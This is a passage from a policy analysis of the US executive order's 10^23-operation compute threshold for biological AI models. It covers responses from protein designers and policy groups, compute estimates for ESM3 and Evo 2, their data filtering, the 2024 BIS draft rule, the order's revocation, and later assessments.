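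The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) was more optimistic about testing. In February 2024 it advised the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was writing the guidance on red-teaming, to prioritize biological threats that could cause very great harm. It wanted tests of whether an AI system made the genetic information needed for a new pandemic pathogen easier to obtain, or such a pathogen cheaper, quicker or simpler to produce. Its published summary covers both chatbots and design tools but does not mention the compute threshold.

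Halstead suggested that governments begin by reviewing the scientific literature for signs that existing tools had dangerous abilities, as researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain had also recommended. Such a review would not create any new designs, and it would work for models of every size. It would come too late to influence a model's release, but the order gave officials no power to stop one. Halstead thought that governments should keep the results secret, since a list of the most dangerous tools would be useful to people who wanted to misuse them.

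The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) called the existing rules, including the order's lower threshold for biology, "a step in the right direction". But it wanted regulators to consider the amount and kind of a tool's training data as well as its compute, so that they could spot risks earlier. It also complained that the rules lacked guidance on what developers should do once they had identified a risky model. NTI suggested screening users' requests and giving access only to people with a legitimate purpose.

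Epoch AI's survey shows why the kind of data matters. About 97% of the sequences in UniProtKB, a large protein database, come from cellular organisms such as animals, plants and bacteria, and only about 2% from viruses. Those 2% amount to roughly 5 million sequences, or about 1 billion amino acids at the average length. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on all of them once would take

6 × 10^9 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^18 operations

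The model would have to train on the data about 17,000 times to reach the biological threshold of 10^23 operations. A developer could therefore train a model only on viruses and stay far below the threshold, while a much larger model trained mostly on harmless organisms would exceed it.

In *Data-Centric AI Governance* (September 2024), Gupta, Walker and colleagues made the same argument about AI in general. They called the general threshold "arbitrary" and said that a small model with the right data could match a large one. Their main example came from image analysis, where a model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 on a test of picking out objects in pictures, while one with 3 billion scored 73.4. The example is not direct evidence about biology, but it is consistent with the performance of MSA Transformer, the small protein model that rivalled ESM2-15B on structure.

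A rule based on data would have its own difficulties, because officials would have to decide which sequences were dangerous and then check whether a developer had used them. CSET had raised a similar problem with the lists of dangerous sequences that companies use to screen DNA orders.

Critics of compute thresholds tended to trust DNA screening more than rules about models. *AI Biorisk*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, called the reporting requirement the order's "most consequential provision" but suggested that regulating AI was the best answer to the biological threat only "on a superficial level". Halstead pointed out that thousands of people could already make viruses from scratch without AI, and that the 1918 influenza virus cost only about $1,000 to make. The order's screening rule covered only federally funded researchers, and he wanted the government to require screening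 for all virus research, including work funded by companies and foundations.

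## How protein-design researchers and the first US developer above the line responded

In the year after the order, protein designers said a lot about biosecurity but very little about the 10^23 threshold. Their two best-known statements, a *Science* editorial in January 2024 and a set of community commitments in March, treat DNA manufacture as the main point for safeguards and mention neither the threshold nor training compute. In June the American start-up EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model trained with more than ten times as many operations as the biological threshold. The announcement gave the approximate number of operations but did not mention the order.

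### Baker and Church on DNA synthesis

On 25 October 2023, five days before Biden signed the order, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit in Seattle on the responsible use of AI in protein design. Academics, companies, funders and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy attended, so officials could have asked the people who build protein models about a threshold. The institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI* does not mention a threshold. It quotes the White House's promise of new standards for screening synthetic DNA and says the institute supports screening.

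The institute had little reason to comment on the threshold. RoseTTAFold, from the laboratory of its director, David Baker, was trained with about 270 times less compute than the threshold. Epoch AI later found that the leading protein language models used about ten times as much compute as leading specialised tools such as AlphaFold. The threshold was therefore likely to affect developers of protein language models first.

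Baker and the Harvard geneticist George Church set out their own policy in *Protein design meets biosecurity*, published in *Science* on 26 January 2024, the day the Commerce Department sent out its first survey. They wanted all DNA orders screened but recognised that screening can miss a newly designed protein that resembles nothing in nature.

Baker and Church proposed recording every DNA sequence that anyone synthesises, with encryption where needed to protect trade secrets. If a new biological threat appeared, investigators could trace its DNA to the source. They could search the records only in exceptional circumstances, under criteria set in advance. The rule would also cover benchtop synthesisers. Baker and Church thought it would work because nobody is likely to create a dangerous agent at the first attempt, so the records would include the earlier attempts.

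The scheme depends on nearly every synthesiser in the world keeping records, since someone could avoid it by using one machine that doesn't. It is also much broader than the order's requirement, because every laboratory that buys a gene would appear in the records, whereas only one known biological model had clearly passed 10^23 when the editorial appeared.

Baker and Church warn in the editorial that "overly restrictive AI regulations" could hold back protein design. The only policy event they mention is the British AI safety summit of November 2023, so it is hard to read this as an objection to the biological threshold. They add that protein-design tools are highly specialised, which should make their risks easier to reduce. Fist had started from the same fact and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that narrow biological models deserved their own rule. Baker and Church do not explain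 in the editorial why specialisation helps. Perhaps a tool with one job has fewer possible misuses to check, but that would not make it safe if the job is designing proteins that screening cannot recognise.

### The community commitments of March 2024

The Seattle summit also led to *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), a voluntary statement for protein designers. More than 90 researchers had signed it when its organisers presented it at a conference in Boston on 8 March, according to Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024). It had 154 signatures a week later and 186 by April 2025.

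Baker, Church, the Nobel laureate Frances Arnold and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz signed. Several developers of large sequence models also signed, including Alexander Rives, who led the work on ESM3, and Ali Madani of Profluent, who had worked on ProGen. GeekWire reported that Google DeepMind's researchers were not among the early signatories, but two were on the list by April 2025.

A separate list of supporters includes people with different views on compute. Tessa Alexanian had co-written the paper that called compute controls impractical for design tools. Edouard Harris worked at Gladstone AI, whose co-founder Jeremie Harris defended the lower threshold in Canada. Both could support the statement because it takes no position on model size.

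The signatories made ten commitments. The most concrete is to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The signatories also promised to help improve that screening, evaluate their software for risks, report worrying research practices, and review the field's risks at regular, secure meetings that could include regulators. Decisions about release start from openness, and developers should limit access only if an evaluation finds a "meaningful" risk that they cannot resolve.

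This approach does not rely on regulation by model size, but does not reject it either. The signatories also agreed to follow commitments on responsible AI that their governments enacted. An American signatory would have found it hard to keep that promise without reporting a model above the 10^23 threshold, though the statement does not mention the order.

The commitments cover much more than the biological threshold did, because the promise to evaluate software applies even to a tool as small as RoseTTAFold. But they are weaker in that developers judge for themselves which risks are meaningful, and nobody checks. They also call for an evaluation before release, when the model is already finished, whereas the order required companies to report a model while they were still planning it.

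Yann LeCun, a senior AI researcher at Meta and New York University, was blunter. In a post that DailyAI quoted, he endorsed the statement and proposed regulating "the protein synthesis machines and firmware, not the AI research itself". He did not mention the biological threshold either, but that principle would rule it out.

### ESM3's training compute

Rives and his colleagues built the ESM2 protein models at Meta, then started EvolutionaryScale. The company raised $142 million in its first funding round, according to Fortune (2024), and announced ESM3 on 25 June 2024. The model works with a protein's amino acid sequence, its three-dimensional structure and keywords for its function. It turns all three into tokens and, like other protein language models, learns by filling in hidden ones. A user can then supply part of a description, such as the positions of a few key amino acids, and the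 model fills in the rest.

Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, reported that the largest version took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, 10.7 times the biological threshold. It has 98 billion parameters, and its data contained 771 billion unique tokens. One pass through the data would take

6 × (98 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 4.5 × 10^23

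This is less than half the reported figure, probably because the model saw much of the data more than once. Turning the formula round gives the number of tokens it must have processed:

(1.07 × 10^24) ÷ (6 × 98 × 10^9) ≈ 1.8 × 10^12

ESM3's training compute works out to 1.8 trillion tokens, or about 2.4 passes through the data. The number of passes is rough because ESM3 merges the sequence, structure and function tokens for each amino acid before processing them, so the formula for training compute should count them as one token. The data included 3.15 billion sequences. At Epoch AI's average of 200 amino acids each, that makes 630 billion positions, and a single pass would take 3.7 × 10^23 operations. The model is well above the 10^23 threshold by any of these counts.

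ESM3 would probably also have met the requirement for "primarily biological sequence data", because amino acid sequences made up about 80% of its unique tokens by the same estimate. The rest were structures and keywords. With 98 billion parameters, it was also large enough for the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

NVIDIA's *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design* puts ESM3's compute at roughly 25 times that of ESM2, the largest American protein model when Biden signed the order. That ratio implies about 4.3 × 10^22 operations for ESM2. The token count that xTrimoPGLM's developers gave for ESM2 implies about twice as much. If NVIDIA's ratio is right, the drafters set the threshold at about 2.3 times the compute of the largest American model. The higher estimate would put the threshold about 10% above that model.

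### Did the extra compute matter?

Hayes and colleagues trained ESM3 in three sizes and tested how well each could design a protein around a binding site, the small group of amino acids that holds another molecule. The tasks covered 46 such molecules, and each model had 128 attempts at each task. The researchers counted a task as solved if at least one design was predicted to fold properly and hold the amino acids in the right places. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of good and bad designs and repeated the test.

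| ESM3 version | Tokens needed to reach 10^23 operations | Tasks solved before fine-tuning | Tasks solved after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 12 trillion | 9.5% | 18.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | 2.4 trillion | 19.0% | 37.4% |
| 98 billion parameters | 170 billion | 26.8% | 65.5% |

This is better evidence for a compute threshold in biology than the small gain in perplexity from ESM2 to xTrimoPGLM. The largest model solved far more tasks than the others, but much of its advantage appeared only after fine-tuning, so an official who had looked at the untuned models would have underestimated the difference. However, a computer program judged the designs, and nobody made them in a laboratory for this test. Holding a molecule in place is also an ordinary goal in drug design.

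The company's most famous result, however, may have come from a model below the biological threshold of 10^23 operations. Hayes and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of ESM3 to design a new green fluorescent protein, a relative of the one that makes some jellyfish glow. It shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known protein. They made the designs in the laboratory, found a dim one in the first batch and a bright one in the second, and estimated that evolution would need over 500 million years to cover the same distance. If this version trained on the same 1.8 trillion tokens as the largest, its training took about 7.6 × 10^22 operations.

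### What EvolutionaryScale withheld

EvolutionaryScale published the weights of ESM3-open, a 1.4-billion-parameter model, for academic research and offered access to its larger models through an online service. Before training the open model, the team removed data that might help someone work with dangerous organisms. It compiled a list of about 4 million viral sequences and another of sequences from the US government's register of dangerous pathogens and toxins, then deleted everything in the training data that closely matched either list. This removed 10.6 million sequences, well under 1% of the total. The team also deleted 9,462 of the 68,103 function keywords, so that users could not ask for proteins by terms related to viruses or toxins.

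To check the filter's effect, the team compared ESM3-open with a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data. One test measured how well each model's predictions of the effects of mutations matched laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none. Filtering lowered the score for viral proteins from 0.28 to 0.17, but barely changed it for other proteins, from 0.46 to 0.45. It had much less effect on predictions of the structure of viral proteins, where the score fell from 0.66 to 0.63.

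So the team could weaken one worrying ability with almost no effect on ordinary research. But the protection was limited, because anyone who wanted predictions about mutations in viral proteins could get better ones than ESM3-open's from EVMutation, a simpler statistical method. Anyone with ESM3-open's weights could also try to train it further on the missing data.

The company gave outside experts the open model and a technical report on its risks. Hayes and colleagues wrote that these reviewers agreed unanimously that the benefits of release greatly outweighed the risks. They thanked the reviewers but did not name them or include their reasoning in the preprint. In a more independent comparison, Villalobos and Atanasov of Epoch AI found in 2025 that fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models had any safeguards. They wrote that capable models tended to have more, and gave ESM3 as an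 example.

The detailed safety tests in the preprint concern ESM3-open, which would have needed about 12 trillion training tokens to reach the biological threshold. The order covered the 98-billion-parameter model, for which the preprint has no comparable tests. Officials could have learned from a report under section 4.2 whether the company had tested that model and how it protected the weights. This is a fair argument for the threshold, even if 10^23 was an arbitrary place to put it.

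### Dealings with the government

EvolutionaryScale was in contact with the government about ESM3 but has said little about this publicly. In its launch post, *ESM3*, the company promised to work with "stakeholders in government, policy, and civil society to keep them informed", to evaluate its models before public deployment, and to take precautions against misuse. These promises closely follow the March commitments, and the preprint cites the community's principles as the guide for the open release.

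Neither the launch post nor the preprint's section on safeguards mentions the order or states whether the company filed a report. The company may have had no form to fill in, since the Commerce Department's January survey seems to have left out biological models. It published the model's parameter count and training compute, so officials could see from the preprint alone that the model had passed 10^23.

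### Burden and openness

Academic developers worried about regulation in general but did not specifically object to reporting at 10^23. The fullest statement came from people associated with Rosetta Commons, a consortium of scientists who develop and use software for designing proteins. They responded to the AI Safety Institute's request for comments in December 2024, after a roundtable, a workshop and a survey of their colleagues. Rosetta Commons (2025) summarised their response without mentioning compute. The response was not an official position of the consortium. The scientists wanted policies based on evidence and thought there was too little evidence about the actual risks of work done on a computer. They wanted controls on DNA synthesis to take priority, and warned against "unduly burdensome barriers" to useful research.

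Section 4.2 required companies to inform the government, not to ask its permission. Reporting would also have cost little compared with training. ESM3's largest version would have needed about 740,000 hours on NVIDIA H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed, or $1.3 million at $1.80 an hour. That is under 1% of what EvolutionaryScale had raised. The company, the first in the US known to have passed the threshold, was therefore the kind of well-funded developer that Heim and Koessler had in mind. University laboratories, which had less money for such paperwork, could argue that the order did not cover them.

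The Rosetta Commons scientists partly answered this by pointing out that even non-binding guidance can affect research through "the incentives and precedents it creates". A funder or university might start to treat 10^23 as the mark of a dangerous model, and a laboratory might then keep its models smaller or its weights private even though no law required it.

It is hard to tell from ESM3 whether the threshold discouraged open release. EvolutionaryScale kept its largest model private, but it was also a business that could sell access, and it did not connect the decision with the order in its launch post. The team later moved to Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, which released open-source ESM models in June 2026, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease* (2026). By then the order was no longer in force and the team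 no longer worked for a business, so either change could explain the more open approach.

The protein designers don't defend 10^23 as a reasonable number in any of these statements. Some biologists did later take up the general idea of a threshold. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a report from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), has a chapter on "quantifiable thresholds for additional review and reporting", and the first measure it discusses is compute.

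## What became of the number: the 2024 draft rule, revocation and later assessments

The Commerce Department never replaced the 10^23 threshold with one of its own. Its draft rule of September 2024 left biological models for a separate survey, and Donald Trump revoked the order four months later, before the department had issued a final rule. By then at least one American biological model was well above the threshold, although training compute in the field had grown more slowly than Epoch AI first estimated. Later research gives little support for using compute to measure what such models can do.

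### The draft rule

BIS published its draft in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024 and asked for comments on several subjects, including the thresholds. The draft left the general threshold at 10^26 operations but changed the definition of a reportable computing cluster. The machines no longer had to be in a single data centre, and the minimum speed of the network connecting them rose from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

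BIS left biological models for the separate survey without proposing a different number or giving a reason for the delay. The text that would have become law contains only the general threshold.

If BIS had finished the rule, a company could have argued that the rule's single threshold for models replaced both of the order's thresholds, because the order's figures applied only until Commerce defined its own technical conditions. BIS evidently thought the biological threshold would still apply, because it still planned a survey based on it.

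The draft answered two questions about counting that the order had left open. A multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations, as in the usual formula, and "training" would include fine-tuning. Counting the pair as one operation would halve the compute a developer reported, which matters near a threshold.

Under the draft rule, a developer would email BIS every quarter about any large training run planned for the next six months, then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. BIS expected up to 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for models and clusters, and estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or eight weeks of one person's time.

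At an assumed $100 an hour, each company would spend $33,000 a year. This is trivial next to the $70 million or more that a training run of 10^26 operations costs, but it would add between 3% and 47% to the cost of chip time for a model just above 10^23. A small biology company would probably have needed fewer hours than a large technology company with several models and clusters, but the same procedure still might not have suited both.

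### Comments on the draft

Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI, addressed the biological threshold in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, even though the draft had postponed it. The comment supports a separate threshold for biology but calls the word "primarily" ambiguous. (It also refers to "biological synthesis data", where the order has "biological sequence data".) Suppose one model trains on 100 units of data, 60 of them biological, and another trains on 200 units, 80 of them biological. The second model uses more biological data, but only the first is "primarily" biological if the word means a majority.

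Epoch AI had described the same gap in January. Encode Justice suggested that BIS address it by setting either an exact percentage or a limit on the total quantity of biological data. A percentage would make the rule clearer but leave the gap open. A limit on quantity would close it, but would treat a model with 100 million parameters like one with 100 billion if both trained on the same sequences. Encode Justice acknowledged that neither method was perfect and that better model designs would soon make a fixed quantity out of date.

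Encode Justice also warned that a narrow biological model far below the threshold could be as risky as a general model above 10^26. Its evidence was a news story about the drug-discovery study that Fist had cited a year earlier. That study did not involve biological sequences.

Other groups commented on compute thresholds in general. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation cited Hooker and asked BIS to base thresholds on performance rather than compute. It added that open-source projects often have no clear owner, so questions about who owns the model weights would be hard to answer. The Center did not mention biology, but this difficulty would have been common there because many developers of biological models publish their weights.

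Two groups that worry about severe risks from AI accepted compute as a temporary measure. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supports it as an "interim and evolving threshold". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) recommends regular updates because better algorithms and fine-tuning let developers get more from the same compute. Encode Justice wanted BIS to revise the thresholds twice a year.

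Hamza Chaudhry's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, focused on what the reports should contain. He asked for the raw data from red-team tests and anonymous profiles of the testers. He argued that an average score could hide a rare but dangerous result, that a single such result could matter a great deal for a risk like a biological attack, and that tests by people who did not know the subject could give false reassurance. These points would have applied to the planned biological survey, especially as few people had experience testing protein models for dangerous abilities.

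The companies that would have had to report did not object in principle. Charlie Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, noted that Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly and OpenAI wanted limits on what BIS could ask and how it could use the answers. The libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation objected, arguing that the Defense Production Act was an emergency law. Bullock thought the government would probably win a lawsuit on that point. He expected BIS to finish some version of the rule unless the next administration scrapped it.

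### The revocation

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office and less than 15 months after it was issued. The biological threshold existed only in the order, so developers no longer had to report a model for passing it, and BIS no longer had to send out the separate survey.

The general threshold was also in the draft rule, but the rule could not create duties until it was final. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, listed the rule as not yet final in November, and BIS had not finished it when Trump took office.

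Even after the revocation, BIS could in principle have completed the rule or surveyed biology companies, because its authority under the Defense Production Act came from an earlier executive order. But it had written the draft to carry out Biden's order, which the new president had just rejected.

### How fast biological models grew

In January 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for biological models had grown by an average of 8.7 to 10.4 times a year over the previous six years. In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov announced an expanded dataset, which they said showed that compute rose quickly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly afterwards.

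Epoch AI measured the slowdown among frontier models, which it defined as the four that had used the most compute at any given time. For protein and DNA language models, it put compute growth since May 2021 at 3.7 times a year, with a likely range of 2 to 6. For specialised tools such as AlphaFold, growth since May 2022 was 2.2 times a year. If these dates are right, growth had slowed for the language models more than two years before Biden signed the order, and for specialised tools almost a year and a half before.

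The evidence for the slowdown is inconclusive. Epoch AI could estimate compute for only 163 of the 361 models in the dataset, and the trend for language models is based on 18. A trend with a break in 2021 fitted those 18 models slightly better than a single steady trend, but the margin of error included no improvement at all. The result also depends on how many models count as the frontier. With the top ten instead of the top four, growth was only 2.7 times a year.

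The slower rate changes the earlier estimate of how long a margin below the threshold would last. At 3.7 times a year, a fivefold margin takes

log(5) ÷ log(3.7) ≈ 1.23 years

or nearly 15 months, and a twofold margin takes a little over six. If the leading models were two to five times below 10^23 in October 2023, they would have reached it between May 2024 and January 2025. EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3 in June 2024, which fits this range, though ESM3 went past the threshold by a factor of ten.

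This makes it more plausible that officials used the same reasoning for both thresholds. Heim and Koessler's estimate of fourfold yearly growth for general models is close to the new figure for biology, so the same fivefold margin would have given both kinds of developer about the same amount of time. But if officials had ESM2-15B in mind, the margin was still only about 10%, which would have lasted less than a month even at the slower rate.

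### Evo 2

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released a much larger model with Stanford, NVIDIA and other partners in February 2025, a month after the revocation. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe a model that learns from DNA. Its larger version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. Evo 2 is only partly a transformer, but the usual formula gives a reasonable estimate:

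6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

That is 22 times the biological threshold. The smaller version, with 7 billion parameters and trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, comes to 1.008 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% above the threshold. The parameter and token counts are rounded by more than that, so they can't be used to tell which side of the threshold the smaller model was on.

| Model | Year | Training compute | Multiple of the biological threshold |
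|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-15B | 2022 | 9 × 10^22 | 0.9 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 2023 | 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
| ESM3, largest version | 2024 | 1.07 × 10^24 | 10.7 |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 2025 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2025 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 |

The table supports the slower growth rate. Evo 2 used about 3.7 times as much compute as xTrimoPGLM-100B had used by the end of June 2023, some 20 months earlier. If the compute used by the largest model had grown 8.7-fold a year, it would have risen more than thirtyfold in that time, to about 2 × 10^25 operations.

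Evo 2 also shows that the order's single threshold of 10^23 operations meant something different for DNA models than for protein models. A gene uses three letters of DNA for each amino acid, so a model that reads DNA one letter at a time needs three times as many operations to process the same protein as a model of equal size that reads amino acids. DNA models also have more data to learn from. The Evo 2 team compiled 8.8 trillion letters, and a model with 1.9 billion parameters would reach the threshold in one pass through them. A protein model would need about 12 billion parameters to reach it in one pass through the known protein sequences.

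Brixi and colleagues left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of Evo 2's training data. They then tested whether the model could predict how mutations affect proteins from viruses that infect humans, and found no correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements. An official who knew only the training compute would have ranked Evo 2 as the most worrying model in the table, even though it had no measurable skill at one of the tasks that most concerned biosecurity researchers.

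That weakness may not last, because the team published the model's weights. Epoch AI warns in its survey of newer models that users can restore an ability missing from an open model by fine-tuning it on the excluded data, using very little compute compared with the original training.

### What the models could do

The study of AI and biology that the order had requested through the Defense Department appeared after the revocation, as the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The committee considered three ways in which someone might misuse biological tools:

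- **Designing toxins and other single molecules.** Existing tools could do this, and some of the designs might escape DNA screening. The committee expected any harm to be local, because a toxin does not spread from person to person.
- **Making an existing pathogen more harmful.** Tools might be able to model particular features linked to virulence, but there was too little data, and the interactions involved were too complex, for them to do this well.
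- **Designing a new virus from scratch.** No tool available at the time could do this, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one. It thought this ability would pose the greatest risk of a pandemic.

These findings give no reason to expect harmful abilities to emerge at 10^23 operations. The committee considered only one such ability already available, protein design, and tools like RoseTTAFold needed far less compute than the threshold. Even the models above the threshold could not design a virus, the most dangerous ability. Scale may still matter, since a future model might need both better data and more than 10^23 operations to design one.

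The committee recommended watching biological data instead, calling it the "leading indicator" of new abilities because developers need a suitable dataset before they can train a model to do something new. Under its "if-then" strategy, officials would decide in advance what to look for when a particular dataset appeared. For example, if researchers established clear links between viral sequences and virulence, the government would test whether models could predict or design virulence. The National Academies summary proposes thresholds for abilities rather than compute.

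Restricting data is harder than monitoring it. The National Academies committee argued that nobody can tell in advance which individual data points to remove to prevent a dangerous ability without also weakening useful ones. Developers would therefore have to exclude large parts of the data, which the committee considered impractical and more likely to hinder research. The results from ESM3 and Evo 2 are somewhat more encouraging, because both teams removed broad groups of viral sequences and still produced models that worked well on other organisms. But such models are little help to someone developing a vaccine, who needs a model that works well on viruses.

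By 2026, Epoch AI had also moved away from compute. Its survey of 1,196 models, most released since September 2024, gives compute much less attention than its surveys of general AI do. Epoch AI explained that the availability and quality of data seemed to limit biological models more than compute did, and that compute might matter even less for misuse. This is a judgement, not an experimental result, and ESM3's largest version did solve many more design problems than its smaller ones. Compute was also harder to estimate in biology because the field uses so many different kinds of model.

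The survey shows that a threshold based on large sequence models would miss much of the field. The most common source of training data was the Protein Data Bank, a collection of protein structures, which 159 models used. UniProt, a database of protein sequences, was second, with 93. Most models had between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and known estimates of training compute ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 operations.

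About one model in five was a fine-tuned version of an existing one. Developers built 58 of these on ESM-2, far more than on any other model. Training even the largest ESM-2 model probably took just under 10^23 operations, and fine-tuning usually adds little compute. Developers could therefore have widely reused the most popular family of biological base models without anyone having to report it.
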